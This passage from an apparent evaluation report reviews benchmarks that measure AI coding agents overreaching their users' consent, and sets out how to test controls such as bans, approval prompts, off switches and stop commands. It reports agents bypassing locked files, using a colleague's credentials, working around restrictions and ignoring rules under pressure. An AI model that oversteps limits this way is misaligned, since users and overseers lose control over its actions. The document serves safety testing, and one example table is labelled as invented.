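The moderate script must trigger every trap the cautious one does, and the overeager script must trigger all of those and at least one that the cautious script avoids. This check removed none of the 505 candidates; the researchers rejected five, all because they duplicated others. Passing the check also doesn't show that a real agent will trigger a trap. In one repeat of the benchmark, no agent triggered four of the 24 kinds of trap.

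The main test used four products and six models in 15 combinations, for about 7,500 runs. The products' permission checks were off, so the results describe what the agents did when nothing reviewed their actions. One product, OpenHands, is an open-source coding agent that tends to ask before continuing. These are the overeager rates for the three models that all four products ran:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
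|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The three more permissive products had rates from 5.4 to 27.7 percent, while OpenHands's ranged from 0.2 to 4.5 percent. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its lower rates didn't come from doing less. But the products differ in their instructions and tools as well as in how readily they ask. To measure the effect of asking, a tester would have to switch it on and off within one product.

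The automatic grading probably overstates the rates somewhat. People reviewed 50 runs, 25 of which the software had flagged as overeager, and agreed with 19 of those flags. They found no violations that the software had missed, but this is weak evidence because they saw its verdicts and only part of each request.

### Tests that state the limit in the prompt

Qu, Zhang and colleagues noticed that a benchmark can hide overreach by describing the limits too clearly. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user consented to. Claude Code ran both versions with three models:

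| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

If a test states the limit, the agent only has to follow it; otherwise the agent has to infer the limit from the request and the files, as it usually must for a real user. A benchmark that always states the limit measures whether the agent follows stated limits, and could wrongly suggest that the agent is good at inferring unstated ones.

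The statement can also hide the effect of another control. If a tester wanted to know whether an approval prompt reduces overreach by GLM-4.6 and left the statement in every request, the overreach rate would already be 0.0 percent without the approval prompt, so adding the prompt could not lower it. A tester should leave the statement out when testing enforcement in code, and compare requests with and without it when testing whether written limits work.

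The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand. Across the 500 scenarios, which varied in wording, files and traps, making the limit explicit lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1 percent in one run of the 76 scenarios and 6.6 percent in another.

### SNARE and a reversed ranking

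OverEager-Bench gives every agent the same scenarios, including many in which a particular agent never overreaches. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to help choose which scenarios an agent receives next. It sorts scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overreach and how the user expresses consent. For each group, it counts the runs with and without overreach, then draws a random overreach rate from the range that fits those counts. It favors the groups with the highest drawn rates.

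If a group has triggered overreach in three of five runs, its estimated rate is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 percent. A group with none in five has an estimated rate of 1/7, or 14 percent. The software will usually choose the first group, but the random draw sometimes selects the second. Each kind of overreach also gets at least 15 runs, so the search still covers the rare kinds.

The researchers ran each of four products with each of five models 500 times. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51 percent were overeager. The rate ranged from 4.8 percent for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 percent for OpenHands with GLM-5. The choice of product accounted for 56 percent of the variation that their statistical model explained, the choice of language model for 21 percent, and particular combinations of the two for the rest.

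SNARE searches for cases where agents overstep and adds small pressures to each scenario, so these percentages measure how easily a tester can provoke overreach. They don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use.

OpenHands was the best of the four products in OverEager-Bench and the worst in SNARE, a later test. With Sonnet 4.6, its overreach rate rose from 1.1 to 42.8 percent, while Claude Code's fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percent. Part of the reversal may come from the scoring, because SNARE counts any file an agent adds or removes without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. The adaptive search probably explains less of it, since overreach didn't become more common as the search went on.

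A product's rank in one such test is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on a user's own tasks. The scenarios are more useful. In SNARE, 26 of them provoked overreach in at least 80 percent of the product and model pairs tested on them, so a tester could start with those to find situations where a control has overreach to prevent.

### Continuing real sessions

Models sometimes recognize a test and change their behavior. To make this less likely, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) started from real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues published. Lim and Neo cut each session partway through and had a second language model simulate both the user and the results of the agent's tool calls for up to three more exchanges. The second model steered the conversation towards a chosen situation, and a judge scored only what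 the agent did after the cut.

The researchers ran 900 audits, using each of 100 sessions in three situations with three models. In a subset of 90, a judge found the continued sessions almost exactly as realistic as the originals, and found scenarios that a model had invented from scratch clearly less realistic. Agents expressed any suspicion that they were in a test in only five of the 900 audits.

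The situations mattered more than the models:

| Situation | Audits in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| The agent's credentials fail, and a colleague's are in a nearby file | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | 6–31% |
| The task requires changing a file that is locked | 87–94% |

The locked file is a good test of a written rule because agents bypassed the lock so often. A lock could be deliberate or a mistake, so the researchers repeated the same 100 sessions with a line in the project's instructions that forbade changing locked files or their permissions. Bypasses fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13 percent for Kimi K3. The share of violations prevented was therefore 100 percent for the first two models and about 85 percent for Kimi K3.

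However, Kimi K3's average score for overreach of any kind did not fall. It was 1.78 on a ten-point scale without the rule and 1.89 with it. The difference is tiny, but it is a reason to measure more than the one action a rule forbids.

The audits are realistic, but a model wrote the tool results, so no real files changed and the judge could assess only the transcript. In some sessions, the agent also never came across the colleague's credentials. If it found them in only 20 of 100 sessions and used them in five, the rate would be 5 percent of all sessions but 25 percent of those in which it had the opportunity. Testers should report both figures.

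### A test for each kind of control

Permission checkers already have suitable measures in their miss and false-block rates. Other controls need tests of their own:

| Control | Situation to create | Run to compare with | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The forbidden action is the easiest way to finish | Same task, no ban | Forbidden effects, permitted work lost |
| Approval prompt | The agent proposes something out of scope | Same task, prompts off | Effects without approval, bad actions people approve |
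| Frequency cap | More occasions for contact than the cap allows | Same day, no cap | Messages delivered, actions taken unasked |
| Off switch | Events and schedules that normally start work | Same events, agent on | New runs and effects |
| Stop | A long job, stopped at random moments | Same job, left to run | Delay, actions completed after the command |

A test of a ban on an effect, such as sending anything outside the company, has to cover every tool that can produce that effect. The test should also continue after the control first blocks the agent, because the agent may try something else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction.

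An approval prompt needs two tests. In the software test, the tester checks that the agent does nothing when the prompt is refused or left unanswered, and that after an approval it does exactly what the prompt showed. The user test measures how often people refuse out-of-scope actions. If the prompt appears for a share *a* of out-of-scope actions and people refuse a share *r* of those, it prevents *a* × *r* of them. For example, a prompt that appears for 95 percent of out-of-scope actions and is refused 60 percent of the time prevents 57 percent of them.

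To test a cap of one message a day, the tester could create five calendar clashes on the same day and count the messages that reach the user's phone and inbox. The count should cover all channels together, and the tester should restart the software partway through, since a restart might reset the counter. The tester should also check whether the assistant, after using up its message, moves more meetings without asking.

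After switching an agent off, the tester has to wait longer than the longest interval between its scheduled runs, because an hour without activity doesn't show that a nightly job has stopped. The tester should then send the kinds of email that used to trigger the agent, restart the computer, and check that the agent remains off.

Testing a stop command takes many trials at different moments, and the slowest trials matter most. Suppose the agent's last effect comes one second after the command in 18 of 20 trials, four seconds after it in one, and 40 seconds after it in another. The average is only 3.1 seconds, but an agent that takes two actions a second could take about 80 more actions in the slowest trial. The test also needs a run of the same job without a stop, because if the job would have finished within a second anyway, the trial can't show that the stop worked.

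### Longer runs, new settings and updates

A control can pass a short test and fail later. ConstraintRot showed this for rules lost in compaction, when the software summarizes the conversation. A test should therefore set the limit early and give the agent a reason to break it only after the software has done so, preferably several times.

Pressure to finish matters too. Lee and colleagues ran their tasks with and without an instruction to see the work through, backed by up to six automatic reminders. They also varied whether the user stated the rule or the agent had to find it in a company document:

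| Where the rule was | Violations in an ordinary run | Violations under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3 percent of the violations under pressure, the rule in the document had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. A tester who types a limit into the request can therefore get a much better result than a company that keeps the same limit in a handbook. The 8.5 percent may be optimistic for long conversations, because the software always kept the user's first message when it summarized the rest.

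Earlier permissions can also change what an agent does. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* compares how agents treat a restricted item with and without an earlier case in which a guard was designed to release a similar item. A tester could approve an email assistant's message to one supplier, then check whether the assistant writes to another without asking.

If an agent can delegate work, the tester should have it delegate the forbidden action to a subagent. A subagent in the same sandbox inherits the sandbox's limits, as in *Permission Denied*, but one on a remote service might not, so it needs a separate test.

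Testers should repeat these tests when the software changes, much as carmakers may need new tests after an update. A result from March may be of little use in judging an agent whose supplier replaced the model in April. Testers also need to record which model was running. Dhuri had planned to use a particular model in Codex, but the test script didn't specify it, so Codex used its default. In 62 steps, Gemini CLI's records listed two different models.

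### An email agent as an example

Suppose a user lets an agent email colleagues but never outsiders. A tester writes 300 different requests that would naturally end with a message to an outsider, such as confirming a delivery with a supplier or offering a job candidate an interview time. Another 100 requests involve only colleagues. The agent works on a test mail server, so nothing reaches a real person, and the tester counts the messages the server accepts.

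The agent handles every request under three conditions. These results are invented:

| | No limit | Written instruction | Rule in the mail software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that led to an outside message (of 300) | 120 | 12 | 0 |
| Requests about colleagues completed (of 100) | 96 | 95 | 84 |

The written instruction lowers violations from 40 to 4 percent. The rule in the software prevents all violations, but with it the agent completes 12 fewer of the requests about colleagues. The tester should find out why. Perhaps the rule treats a team's mailing list as external because one contractor is on it, which the user could fix with an exception.

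The tester should also look at the software's log. If the software blocked 115 attempts, the rule clearly restrained the agent. If it blocked only three, the agent mostly held back on its own, perhaps because it knew about the rule. The user is equally safe in this test either way, but in the second case the tester has seen the software stop only three messages.

### What zero violations can show

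The rule's perfect score doesn't mean that its violation rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a control is never violated in 300 runs, the true violation rate is below about 1 percent, but after only 27 runs without a violation, the rate could be as high as about 11 percent. The two models that never bypassed the locked file in Lim and Neo's 100 sessions could still do so up to about 3 percent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

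Even a 1 percent violation rate may be too high, because an agent that meets five situations a day that could prompt a violation would break the rule about 18 times a year. Results from small groups of runs are especially unreliable. In SNARE, 57 of the 480 combinations of product, model and kind of overreach had no violations, typically in about 20 runs each. An agent with a true violation rate of 6 percent has a 29 percent chance of no violations in 20 runs.

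The formula also assumes that each run adds new information. Suppose the tester writes only ten requests and runs each one 30 times. That still makes 300 runs, but an agent that handles a request safely once will probably do so again. If one in ten possible requests would always defeat the control, there is a 35 percent chance that the tester's ten include none of them, and repeating those ten will not reveal the problem.

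Statisticians allow for this with a number *ρ*, which is 0 if runs of the same request are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. With *N* runs in total and *m* runs of each request,

effective number of runs = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| *ρ* | Effective number of runs | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A tester who has seen no violations can't estimate *ρ* from the results, because every run ended the same way. It is safer to assume that repeated runs add little information.

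Whether a study treats its runs as independent or groups them can change its conclusion. Dhuri checked whether possible faults in the agents' code became more common over three steps, as the rules file became less recent. Treating every sequence of steps as independent gave an increase of between 0.11 and 4.93 faults per 100 lines, which would have counted as a real effect. Grouping the sequences by project gave a range from −0.08 to 4.96, which includes zero. OverEager-Bench treats all runs as independent, so some of the differences it reports may be less certain than they look. With 300 runs, a tester usually learns more from 300 different situations than from ten situations repeated 30 times each.
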